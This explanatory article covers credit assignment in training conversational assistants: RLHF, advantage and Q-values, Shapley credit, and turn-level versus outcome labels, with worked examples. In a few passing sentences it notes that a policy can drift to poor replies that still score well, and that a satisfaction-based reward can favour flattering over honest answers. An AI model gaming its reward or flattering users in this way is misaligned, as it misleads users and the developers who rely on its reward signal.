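# Assigning credit for a conversation's outcome to individual assistant turns

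## How assistants are trained on conversations, and where the credit problem arises

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each decision in a series contributed to a result that becomes known only later. It is one of the oldest problems in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. It arises for an AI assistant when a conversation is judged by its outcome, such as whether the user got the right answer or completed a booking. Training adjusts the probability of particular replies at particular points in the conversation, so a person or procedure has to decide which replies a good or bad outcome should count for or against.

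### A conversation as a series of decisions

In a conversation, messages from the user alternate with replies from the assistant. One complete reply is a *turn*, and researchers usually treat it as a single action, although the language model produces it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Everything in the conversation before the reply is the *history*. The assistant chooses replies according to its *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible reply given the history.

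*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) models a conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. The user opens with a message $x_1$, the policy replies with $y_1$, the user answers with $x_2$, and so on for a fixed number of turns. At turn $t$, the state is the history $h_t = (x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_t)$, and the action is the reply $y_t$, which the policy samples with probability $\pi(y_t \mid h_t)$. The next user message comes from a separate probability distribution, $P(x_{t+1} \mid h_t, y_t)$, which describes how users respond. A single reward arrives after the last reply.

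In this model the user is part of the environment. The user's next message depends on the reply, but the policy does not choose it, and the same reply may bring thanks from one person and an irritated correction from another. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, stress this difference from methods that treat one long answer as a series of small decisions. The model writes every token of a long answer, but the user writes part of a conversation, so chance enters at every exchange and a good reply can be followed by a bad outcome.

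A reply also affects what the assistant learns next. A clarifying question may bring out a requirement the user hadn't stated, and a tutor's hint changes what the student writes back. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that the quality of a turn depends on its immediate helpfulness and on how it shapes later turns. The survey's model also includes a hidden state for things such as the user's goals and progress on the task, because the transcript shows these only in part.

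### From preferences to training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that made language models into usable assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

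From these comparisons the researchers trained a *reward model*, a model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. The link between comparisons and numbers is a simple formula. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give each option a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring option a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point gap gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so a single score has no meaning until somebody fixes a zero point.

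In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model trained by imitation, because a policy that drifts far enough can produce poor replies that still score well.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons during live conversations. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two possible replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. The first dataset held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from conversations in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. Each choice is a *turn-level label*,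 which is a judgement of one reply or of two replies to the same history. The worker made each choice before seeing the rest of the conversation.

Three algorithms recur in this literature. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which OpenAI and Anthropic both used in 2022, makes a reply more probable when its reward is higher than the prediction of a *critic*, a second model trained to predict rewards. It also limits the size of each change. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) uses no critic. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and credits each one by how far its score is above or below the group's average. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. It adjusts the policy directly to make the preferred reply in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

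### Training only the next reply

OpenAI's 2022 training environment was a bandit, a term taken from slot machines, where each pull pays out at once and has no effect on the next. The environment presented a prompt, took one reply, computed a reward and stopped. Developers easily adapted this setup to conversations by treating everything through the user's final message as one long prompt and training only the final reply. Gao and colleagues describe this conversion, which is the usual one, and the DPO experiments on Anthropic's conversations used it too.

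This simplification let developers keep the same data format, reward model and optimiser. Nobody had to play the user during training, because the conversation histories were already recorded, and each reply received its score immediately. The simplification also suited what people were using these models for. Chat made up only 8.4 per cent of the prompts in OpenAI's comparison data, while requests to generate a piece of text made up 45.6 per cent. The method worked very well on prompts of this kind. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

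This approach causes two separate problems in longer conversations. The first is that the stored histories contain an earlier policy's replies, whereas in use the assistant has to continue from its own. If the new policy tends to misread a request in its second reply and the old one did not, the training histories never include that mistake, so the new policy gets no practice recovering from it. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch covariate shift. Gao and colleagues connect it with reports that language models struggle to ask for missing information and to correct their own mistakes.

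The other problem is that the reward covers only the reply. What the user does afterwards affects the score only if the person or model giving it correctly predicts what will happen. Shani and colleagues describe an assistant that lacks the information to answer well. Asking for details may then be better than answering directly, but a rater can hardly tell without seeing what the user says and how the assistant uses it. Collecting fresh histories from the current policy would fix the mismatch but not this problem, because a developer can still score each reply as if the conversation ended there.

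Some well-known tests have the same limitation. MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-turn dialogues, fixes the user's questions in advance, so a model's first reply doesn't affect the second question. Li and colleagues call such tests static and use "interactive" only for tasks in which the model's replies change what it sees later.

### What can count as the outcome

The alternative is to reward the *conversation-level outcome*, meaning the success or harm of the whole conversation. Somebody then has to observe that outcome and turn it into a number or a comparison.

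| Kind of outcome | Who observes it | When it becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Task success (the code passes its tests, the booking goes through) | A program that checks the result, or the user | Usually at the end |
| User satisfaction | The user | At the end, if the user gives a rating |
| Overall quality, alone or against another conversation | A human rater or an AI judge with the transcript | After the conversation ends |
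| A sale, or its price | The seller | At the purchase |
| A change in the user's mood | The user, or a simulator that plays the user | During the conversation or after it |
| Harm (a bad decision, a lost sum of money) | The user, other people, or nobody | Sometimes long afterwards |

Researchers often merge several of these. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators commonly treat naturalness, task completion and user satisfaction as parts of one quantity, "human preference", and that a strong language model has become the standard judge of it. In the MT-Bench study, such judges agreed with human evaluators more than 80 per cent of the time, but the dialogues had only two turns, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a model can judge a forty-turn conversation.

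*Trajectory-level feedback* is a judgement of one whole conversation or a comparison of two. Someone judging a whole conversation can see consequences that someone labelling a single reply has to guess at, but only if they appear in the transcript. The judgement also depends on whose interests the observer considers. In one of Shani and colleagues' test environments, an AI car dealer bargains with a simulated buyer, and the reward is the sale price. A buyer would rank the same conversations in nearly the reverse order.

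Harm is the hardest outcome to score because it often happens outside the conversation. OpenAI's labellers at first had to mark whether a reply was potentially harmful. The researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text, and had labellers mark features visible in the text instead, such as sexual or violent content. Mood is easier to score with simulated users, since real users don't provide a score after every reply. In *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing a user's emotions, the simulator updates the user's emotional state after every reply, and the researchers use those updates as rewards.

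### The credit assignment problem

The classic statement of the credit problem predates chatbots. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, considered a machine that learns to play chess, where a vast number of internal decisions lead to a single win or loss. Minsky thought that dividing the credit equally among those decisions would work only if they were sufficiently independent of one another, and that machines built this way would be weak problem solvers. He cited a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write very small computer programs. Whenever one of them ran successfully, the learning rule favoured its individual instructions. Friedberg's program took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have, because instructions work in groups and crediting each one separately missed what made the group succeed.

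Replies in a conversation depend on each other in much the same way. Suppose a user wants to know how much paint to buy for a room. The assistant asks for the measurements in its first reply, and the user says the room is four metres by five, with walls 2.5 metres high. In its second reply, the assistant correctly calculates the wall area as 45 square metres. The user reads on the tin that a litre covers ten square metres, and the assistant works out 4.5 litres in its third reply. The user then mentions that the walls are dark blue and will be painted white. In its fourth reply, the assistant recommends a matt finish but doesn't change the quantity. The user asks whether a five-litre tin will be enough, and the assistant confirms that it will in its fifth reply. In its sixth, it adds a roller and a tray to the shopping list. The job needs at least two coats, but the user leaves with enough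 paint for only one.

The training record for this conversation contains six replies and one failure, but nobody has marked which reply was at fault. The third gave a figure for a single coat without saying so, though nothing at that point suggested that a second would be necessary. In the fourth, the assistant didn't use the decisive fact, which had just come up. In the fifth, it approved the wrong amount and missed the last good chance to correct it. Careful readers would probably blame the fourth or the fifth, but they might disagree about which. A learning algorithm that receives only the failure has no basis for singling out either. If it blames every turn equally, which is called *uniform credit*, it makes the assistant a little less likely to ask for measurements, which was the most useful thing the assistant did.

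Some of this error averages out over a large number of conversations, since the assistant will also ask for measurements in conversations that end well. The longer the conversations are, the more of them this takes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns for conversations and tool-using tasks, and cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a task of that length fails because of one wrong step at turn 3, dozens of correct steps after it receive the same penalty.

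The standard algorithms do not solve the credit problem when developers apply them to whole conversations. GRPO reduces an entire dialogue to one reward, as *MICA* (2026), a paper on training for emotional support, points out. PPO relies on a critic whose errors can accumulate over a long exchange. Researchers have proposed many alternatives. Zhang counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 whose main contribution is a new way of assigning credit, 31 of them wholly or partly for tasks in which a model acts over many turns. The count is a rough guide, since it comes from one author's search rather than a systematic review.

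These methods do not all estimate the same thing. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) collected the ways researchers had restated Minsky's question since 1961. Some researchers ask how relevant past decisions were to an outcome, and others ask how much an action influences future rewards. The survey found that researchers broadly agree on the informal idea of credit but rarely discuss what it is mathematically. Most work relies on a proxy, usually an estimate of the reward to expect after an action, but a high expected reward does not by itself show that the action made any difference.

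## What it means for one turn to deserve credit

A reply makes a difference to an outcome when a different reply would probably have led to a different outcome. To measure this, a researcher has to choose which other reply to compare with, who continues the conversation afterwards, how far ahead to look and how to score the result. Zhang points out that each set of choices defines a different quantity. The standard set in reinforcement learning defines the *advantage*.

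### Return, value, Q-value and advantage

Let $r_k$ be the reward after turn $k$ in a conversation of $T$ turns. The *return* from turn $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. In this section it equals 1, and the only reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, comes at the end of the conversation. The expected return is then the probability of success.

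The *value* of a history is the expected return if the present policy $\pi$ continues from there. The *Q-value* of a reply is the expected return after that reply, with the present policy choosing all the later ones. The advantage is the difference between them:

$$V^\pi(h_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid h_t], \qquad Q^\pi(h_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid h_t, y_t],$$

$$A^\pi(h_t, y_t) = Q^\pi(h_t, y_t) - V^\pi(h_t).$$

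The value of a history is the average of the Q-values of the possible replies, weighted by how probable each reply is. A reply therefore has a positive advantage if it leads to better results than the assistant's average reply to the same history, and the advantages at any history average to zero with the same weights.

*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) defines a reply's "multiturn-aware reward" as the score of the whole conversation, averaged over the ways it might continue after that reply. This is in effect a Q-value for conversations with a user. The reward includes later turns because replies that are good individually may not make a good conversation. For example, an assistant helping to write an article can draft a good introduction and a good conclusion that don't fit together.

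In an easy conversation almost every reply has a high Q-value, and subtracting the value removes what was already expected from the conversation history. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, justify the subtraction with the statistical definition of a causal effect, which is the difference between the outcome of one treatment and what would have happened under another. With more than two possible actions, it isn't obvious which one to compare with. They compare each action with what would normally have happened, and the difference is exactly the advantage.

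### The ask-or-guess example

A user makes an ambiguous request. In its first reply, the assistant either guesses what the user means or asks a clarifying question, each with probability 0.5. Guessing succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If the assistant asks, the user answers, and the assistant's second reply uses that answer with probability 0.75 and otherwise ignores it. Using the answer always leads to success, while ignoring it leads to success 20 per cent of the time.

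The Q-value of asking and the value of the opening history are

$$Q(\text{ask}) = 0.75 \times 1.0 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.8,$$

$$V(\text{start}) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6.$$

Asking therefore has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, and guessing has an advantage of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. After the user answers the question, the value is 0.8. Using the answer then has an advantage of +0.2, and ignoring it has an advantage of −0.6.

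If the assistant asks, ignores the answer and fails, the credits are +0.2 and −0.6, which add up to −0.4. But the return is 0, which is 0.6 below the starting value. The remaining −0.2 is due to chance, because the assistant still had a 20 per cent probability of success after ignoring the answer.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, prove that every return splits up in this way. Without discounting, their result is

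$$G_1 = V^\pi(h_1) + \sum_t A^\pi(h_t, y_t) + \sum_t B_t.$$

They describe the advantages as skill and the terms $B_t$ as luck. Each $B_t$ is the difference between the value of the situation that followed a reply and the average value of the situations that could have followed it. They model this randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player called nature. In a conversation, nature's moves include everything the user writes.

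| What happens | Probability | Credit, turn 1 | Credit, turn 2 | Chance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, succeed | 0.200 | −0.2 | none | +0.6 | 1 |
| Guess, fail | 0.300 | −0.2 | none | −0.4 | 0 |
| Ask, use the answer, succeed | 0.375 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ask, ignore the answer, succeed | 0.025 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.8 | 1 |
| Ask, ignore the answer, fail | 0.100 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |

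In each row, the starting value of 0.6, the credits and the chance term add up to the return. Ignoring the answer gets a credit of −0.6 even in the rare conversation that succeeds, and asking gets +0.2 even in the conversation that fails. Uniform credit, which is the return minus the starting value, would give both replies −0.6 in the failed conversation.

### How credit depends on later replies and on the user

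Suppose the assistant always ignores the user's answer. Asking then succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, so the starting value falls to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 and the advantage of asking becomes −0.1. The question is as sensible and the answer as informative as before, but asking is now worse than guessing for this assistant, and training on the advantage will teach it to ask less. The advantage is positive only if the assistant uses the answer more than a quarter of the time. At exactly a quarter, asking succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the same as guessing.

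An assistant in training that cannot yet use answers well can therefore learn to stop asking, and then it gets little practice in using them. One remedy is to calculate the advantage as if a different policy continued the conversation. *Rewarding Progress* (2024), a paper on step-by-step reasoning, calls such a policy a *prover*. With a prover that asked as often as the assistant but always used the answer, the Q-value of asking would be 1.0 and the starting value would be 0.7, so asking would have an advantage of +0.3. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a version in which the prover is the best of four attempts by a reference model.

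The strongest available prover isn't necessarily the best choice, and a weak one can sometimes help train a stronger model. The analysis in *Rewarding Progress* implies that a prover helps only if its chance of success differs enough between the steps the trained model might take. A prover that can succeed from anywhere gives every step the same credit.

The standard of comparison also changes during training. If the assistant learns to ask nine times out of ten, the starting value rises to 0.76. Asking then gets only +0.04, and guessing gets -0.36. The two replies still differ by 0.4, but asking earns little credit because it is now the usual reply, which brings the starting value close to the value of asking.

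Credit isn't always so sensitive to later behaviour. Pan and colleagues show that an action's advantage depends on the later policy only up to the point where the action stops affecting future rewards. If the user moves on to an unrelated question, the assistant's handling of it adds the same amount to the Q-value and to the value, so it cancels out of the advantage. When they trained a program to play a simplified version of the arcade game Breakout, the advantages changed less from one update to the next than the Q-values did. They expect advantages to be less stable where actions lead to completely different futures. An assistant faces such a choice when it decides whether to ask or guess.

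The user's behaviour matters in the same way. If half of all users gave up when the assistant asked them a question, asking would succeed 40 per cent of the time and have no advantage over guessing. An average over patient and hurried users may describe neither group well. Wu and colleagues use a language model to play the user, so they estimate a reply's value with that simulated user, and their estimates apply to real people only as far as the simulation is accurate.

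Zhang proves that when the transcript leaves out part of what determines the outcome, even the sign of the credit can be impossible to recover from the records. Suppose that an assistant consults a stored profile that the records omit. It asks half of its users a question, answers the other half directly and succeeds with everyone. If the first group needed the question and the second group wouldn't have minded one, asking everyone would raise the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with answering everyone directly. If the first group could have done without the question and the second group would have left if asked, asking everyone would lower the rate by 50 points. The transcripts are the same in both cases. An experimenter could tell which case holds by restoring the full starting conditions, including the profile, and trying both replies.

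### Credit and the quality of a reply

A reply can be excellent without affecting the conversation's outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of a task in which the first action alone determines the result. After a good first action, any later action is optimal, but none contributes to the success. Similarly, in the paint conversation, the reply that added a roller and a tray to the shopping list was useful to the user but had no effect on whether there was enough paint.

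In *TCPO*, Liao, Chen and Tang (2026) tested how much this distinction matters when every turn already has a score. A model attempts a maths or programming problem, an automatic checker scores the attempt from 0 to 1, and the model revises it, with up to three turns for maths and five for code. A turn may score high only because the model left a correct answer unchanged. A failed attempt may help a later one succeed, and a late revision may spoil a correct answer.

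TCPO converts the scores into credit by making three comparisons. It counts an attempt as an improvement only if it scores higher than every earlier attempt in the same run. If an attempt brings no improvement before the problem is solved, TCPO compares the best score that came later with what followed similar attempts in other runs. For the least predictable of these attempts, it also samples eight alternatives from the same history and scores them.

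The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different kinds of credit and counted a problem as solved if any of eight runs reached a correct answer.

| Credit used in training | MATH-500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for the whole run | 56.6% | 27.9% |
| Each turn's own score | 59.0% | 30.3% |
| Change from the previous score | 59.8% | 30.4% |
| TCPO without the sampled alternatives | 63.4% | 31.7% |
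| Full TCPO | 65.2% | 32.2% |

In maths, giving each turn its own score added 2.4 points, and converting the scores into credit added another 6.2. In code, the conversion added only 1.9. This is reasonable evidence that scores and credit differ in practice, but the tasks had an automatic checker and no user.

A clarifying question would be a hard case for scores like these, because it contains no solution to check. *ProCredit* (2026), a method for tasks in which a model acts over many turns, has the same problem because it rewards each turn for the change in measured progress, $r_t = c(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$, where $\Phi_t$ is the progress after turn $t$ and $c$ sets the scale. A query changes nothing the checks measure, so its progress reward is zero. In the ask-or-guess example, however, asking raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8 before the assistant has done any of the task. To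 compensate, *ProCredit* also credits each turn with the final outcome and later progress.

Scores are less reliable where no exact checker exists. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained to score reasoning steps can reward work that is fluent but wrong. Human approval has a similar weakness, since a rater may prefer a confident guess to a clarifying question because the guess looks more complete.

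### Credit and moral blame

A negative advantage means a reply lowered the expected return, and the developer decides what goes into the return. If the return is the user's satisfaction, an honest answer that disappoints the user can have a negative advantage and a flattering one can have a positive advantage, so the advantage doesn't measure whether the assistant acted well.

Moral blame also depends on what someone knew. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The doctor caused the death, but may not be to blame if he didn't know the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. In another example, only one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman is fully responsible for the death and the others aren't responsible at all. But each of the ten has a degree of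 blame of 1/10, because blame here means the responsibility a person should expect to bear, given what he knows.

The advantage partly accounts for what the assistant didn't know, because the value of a history is an average over all the users who might have written it. In the paint conversation, the assistant calculated 4.5 litres before the user mentioned the dark walls. If that answer would have been right for most users at that point, it could have a positive advantage, and the later mention of the dark walls would count as bad luck.

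The two ideas differ over what an assistant should have known, which Halpern thinks may matter more in legal arguments than what a person actually knew. Suppose that an assistant misses a warning sign 95 per cent of the time, that missing it always leads to failure and that noticing it always leads to success. The value of the history is 0.05, so missing the sign has an advantage of only −0.05. Most people wouldn't accept the assistant's bad habit as an excuse for missing the sign. In training, the small penalty does little harm, because the rare reply that notices the sign has an advantage of +0.95.

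### Mistakes that are repaired, and good replies with bad luck

Under the definition, a turn that makes a mistake gets negative credit even if the assistant later corrects the mistake and the conversation ends well. Suppose an assistant makes a certain mistake in one conversation out of five and later repairs it half the time. A conversation succeeds if the mistake never happens or if the assistant repairs it, so the chance of success at the start is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Making the mistake lowers that chance to 0.5, an advantage of −0.4, and repairing it raises the chance to 1, an advantage of +0.5.

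If the assistant always repaired the mistake, both advantages would be zero, which is correct if only the final result matters. A user who had to wait through the correction might disagree, so the developer can include the user's time in the return. Wu and colleagues do something similar by subtracting a penalty for long conversations.

In principle, bad luck after a good reply doesn't reduce the credit the reply deserves. Pan and Schölkopf compare this to two people who buy lottery tickets, one of whom wins. Both tickets had the same expected return, so the winner deserves no extra credit for choosing those numbers. Likewise, a good reply keeps its advantage if the booking website then crashes. In practice, somebody has to estimate the expected returns, and an estimate based on a single conversation includes all of that conversation's luck.

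### Two replies that are each enough to cause the harm

The advantage gives a stranger result when two mistakes are each enough to cause the same failure. Suppose an assistant helping a user apply for a permit gives the wrong deadline in its second reply and the address of the wrong office in its fifth. If it had made only one of these mistakes, the application would still have failed, because the form would have been either late or sent to the wrong office. Removing one mistake at a time therefore suggests that neither made any difference.

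Now suppose that the assistant makes each mistake one time in ten, independently, and that the application succeeds if it makes neither. The starting value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Giving the wrong deadline reduces the chance of success to zero, so that reply has an advantage of −0.81. When the assistant then gives the wrong office, the chance of success is already zero, so this reply has an advantage of zero. The assistant can still learn not to give the wrong office from conversations in which it gets the deadline right, where that mistake has an advantage of −0.9. But blaming only the earlier mistake seems an arbitrary way to explain this particular failure.

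We can also divide the blame using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. We start with a version of the conversation in which both replies are correct and put the mistakes back one at a time. Whichever mistake goes in first, the wrong deadline or the wrong office, causes the whole loss, and the other adds nothing. The Shapley value is the average loss a mistake adds over all possible orders, so each mistake gets half of the blame.

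For a conversation with $T$ replies, let $f(Z)$ be the joint contribution of a set of replies $Z$. The share of reply $t$ is

$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \text{ without } t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\bigl[f(Z \text{ with } t) - f(Z)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is what reply $t$ adds to the set, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those replies come before it. The shares of credit add up to the total contribution. Replies that contribute equally get equal shares, and a reply that never adds anything gets zero.

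The Shapley value also divides credit between replies that succeed only in combination. If a success needs both of two replies, each gets half the credit. A test that removes one reply at a time would give each reply full credit, counting the success twice, because removing either one makes the conversation fail.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern offer another measure for cases like these, the *degree of responsibility*. It equals $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. Each of the two permit mistakes has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The degrees need not add up to 1. In an election won 11 to 0, each voter has a degree of 1/6, and in one won 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. The review *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016)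 reports that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

### Using the Shapley value on a sequence of decisions

A researcher can't simply delete a reply from a conversation, because the user's next message was an answer to it. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replace the chosen actions with ones drawn from a baseline policy and resample what follows wherever a replacement changes the situation.

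With the assistant's own policy as the baseline, this gives slightly different credits from the advantage in the ask-or-guess example. In the conversation where the assistant asks, uses the answer and succeeds, redrawing only the first reply gives an expected success rate of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, a loss of 0.3. Redrawing only the second gives 0.8, a loss of 0.2, and redrawing both gives 0.6, a loss of 0.4. Asking therefore contributes 0.3 in one order and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 in the other, an average of 0.25. Using the answer gets the remaining 0.15. Asking gets more credit than its advantage of 0.2 because the assistant did use the answer in this conversation, whereas the advantage allows for the possibility that it wouldn't.

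The choice of baseline can greatly change how credit is distributed. Li, Lee and Bareinboim calculated credit for a 13-step route through a small grid, in which the player has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the baseline was random behaviour, credit was spread almost evenly over the steps. When it was a policy that could already find its way but ignored walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, because that policy would have taken them anyway.

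The main obstacle to using this method for conversations is the amount of computation it needs. A conversation with 20 replies has 2²⁰, or just over a million, sets of replies to consider, and each one may need a new simulated conversation. Li, Lee and Bareinboim avoid this by sampling a few sets. In a 100-step task where at most two actions mattered, their method learned more reliably than all ten alternatives when the rewards were noisy, though several did as well or better without noise. In another task, where success needed an unbroken chain of correct actions, the method got worse as the chain grew, because random replacements almost always broke the chain. All of these tests used small artificial worlds with a handful of possible actions, so they are weak evidence about long conversations in ordinary language.

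The permit example shows how far the measures can differ, and each suits a different purpose. The Shapley figures in the table use correct replies as the baseline.

| Measure | Wrong deadline | Wrong office | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one reply at a time | 0 | 0 | A cheap search for a single decisive reply |
| Advantage | −0.81 | 0 | Deciding which replies training should make more or less probable |
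| Shapley value | −0.5 | −0.5 | Dividing one known result among several replies |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.5 | 0.5 | Judging how critical each reply was |

For training, the choice matters less than these figures suggest. Li, Lee and Bareinboim prove that exact Shapley credit changes the policy in the same average direction as the final return does, and the same is true of the exact advantage. The three differ in how noisy they are, and therefore in how many conversations training needs. This guarantee does not hold for estimates with systematic errors.

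None of these measures can replace a judgement of the reply itself. If an assistant gives dangerous instructions to a user who would never follow them, the reply has no effect on the outcome and may get no blame. A developer who wants to discourage such replies has to penalise them directly.

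## Labels on single turns

The most direct way to assign credit is to have a rater judge each reply. Most reward models for assistants learn from such turn-level labels, which differ in what the rater judges and how much of the conversation the rater sees.

### Three things a rater may be judging

A rater may judge how good a reply is now (a quality label), predict how it will affect the rest of the conversation (a forecast label), or report afterwards what effect it had (a hindsight label).

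*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected quality labels from 3,603 people in five countries. The participants ranked replies by how well each fitted their own preferences, values and interests. This criterion doesn't mention later turns.

Annotators in *When and How to Ask* (2026) read conversations in which an assistant recommends things to a user, and judged at selected turns whether the assistant needed to ask about the user's preferences. Each label is the majority judgment of three people. These labels are closer to forecasts, because judging whether a question is necessary requires some idea of how the conversation would go without it.

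*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) used hindsight labels. Participants used an assistant to plan recipes, gifts, trips or how to learn a new skill. After each conversation, they rated their satisfaction with every reply, knowing what had followed it.

| Label | What the rater judges | What the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | The reply as it stands | The history and the reply |
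| Forecast | The reply's probable effect on the rest of the conversation | The history and the reply |
| Hindsight | The effect the reply actually had | The history, the reply and some or all of what followed |

Raters see the same text whether they give a quality label or a forecast. Only their instructions and habits differ, so a developer often can't tell which of the two a stored preference is. Hindsight labels are easier to recognise. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), for example, crowdworkers judged a reply's relevance without seeing the user's next message, and its usefulness after seeing it.

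### The case for labelling turns

Turn labels give a developer much more information per conversation than a single label on the whole conversation. A pass-or-fail verdict on a twenty-turn conversation carries at most one bit, while twenty choices between pairs of replies can carry up to twenty bits. Each choice also identifies a specific reply that training should make more or less probable, so the developer doesn't have to work out which turns led to the verdict.

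Each label can also be less noisy than an outcome, which depends partly on chance events later in the conversation. In the ask-or-guess example, if one conversation starts with a question and another starts with a guess, the question leads to the better result 48 per cent of the time, the guess does so 8 per cent of the time, and they tie 44 per cent of the time. A rater who understands the request can prefer the question straight away. This advantage should grow in longer conversations, where more can happen after the reply.

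Labels on single turns still contain a good deal of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons between the same pairs of replies after three days, and they preferred the same reply both times in 68.0 per cent of cases. If each person has a settled preference and every label matches it with the same probability, that probability would be 80 per cent, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If five raters shared the preference and made independent errors at this rate, their majority would be right about 94 per cent of the time, so using more raters can reduce this kind of noise.

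Narrower questions may further reduce disagreement between raters. The crowdworkers for *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations with text and images, scored single turns on four criteria before scoring the whole conversation on five. This procedure raised agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the figure doesn't separate the effect of judging single turns from that of using explicit criteria.

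Finally, the rater can label a turn immediately, so the developer doesn't have to wait for an outcome that may appear weeks later or build a user simulator whose mistakes would get into the training signal.

### The argument from the unseen future

The case against turn labels is that a reply's value depends on what follows it, which the rater cannot see. The labels can therefore be wrong in a consistent direction, and collecting more of them then only increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer. Shani and colleagues similarly argue that comparing replies in the middle of a conversation could introduce destructive biases.

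The value of some replies depends on how the conversation continues. Shani and colleagues give the example of a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks bad on its own but may lead to a higher final price. Other replies, such as a false date or dangerous instructions, are bad however the conversation continues. A conversation's final reply has no later turns, although it can still affect what the user does afterwards. For replies that don't depend on later turns, a quality label may be all a developer needs.

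The second premise describes how developers usually collect labels, but they could instead show the rater the user's next message, which is already in the stored conversation. Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Turing*, tested how much difference this makes. They took 30 replies from each of four collections of dialogues, two from task systems such as a bus information line and two of general conversation. Four raters scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how satisfactory it was, with and without the user's next message.

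The raters agreed more once they had seen that message. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.62 for the bus line and from 0.17 to 0.35 for Switchboard, one of the collections of general conversation. In one exchange, the bus system asked where the caller wanted to leave from, and the caller said "eight". The system responded with an example of a complete request, about a bus to the airport. This looked like a poor reply and got a 2. The score rose to 5 once raters saw that the caller had then given a street name, which the system needed.

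The conclusion also requires the errors to lean one way, and in this study they did. If the score given with the user's next message is taken as correct, the score given without it was too high in 35.0 per cent of cases and too low in 18.6 per cent. However, the study was small, and the raters were the researchers themselves, who were guessing the user's satisfaction from a single message. The score for one reply about a climbing trip fell from 5 to 3 because the user then changed the subject, which might mean that the user was bored or that the question had been answered.

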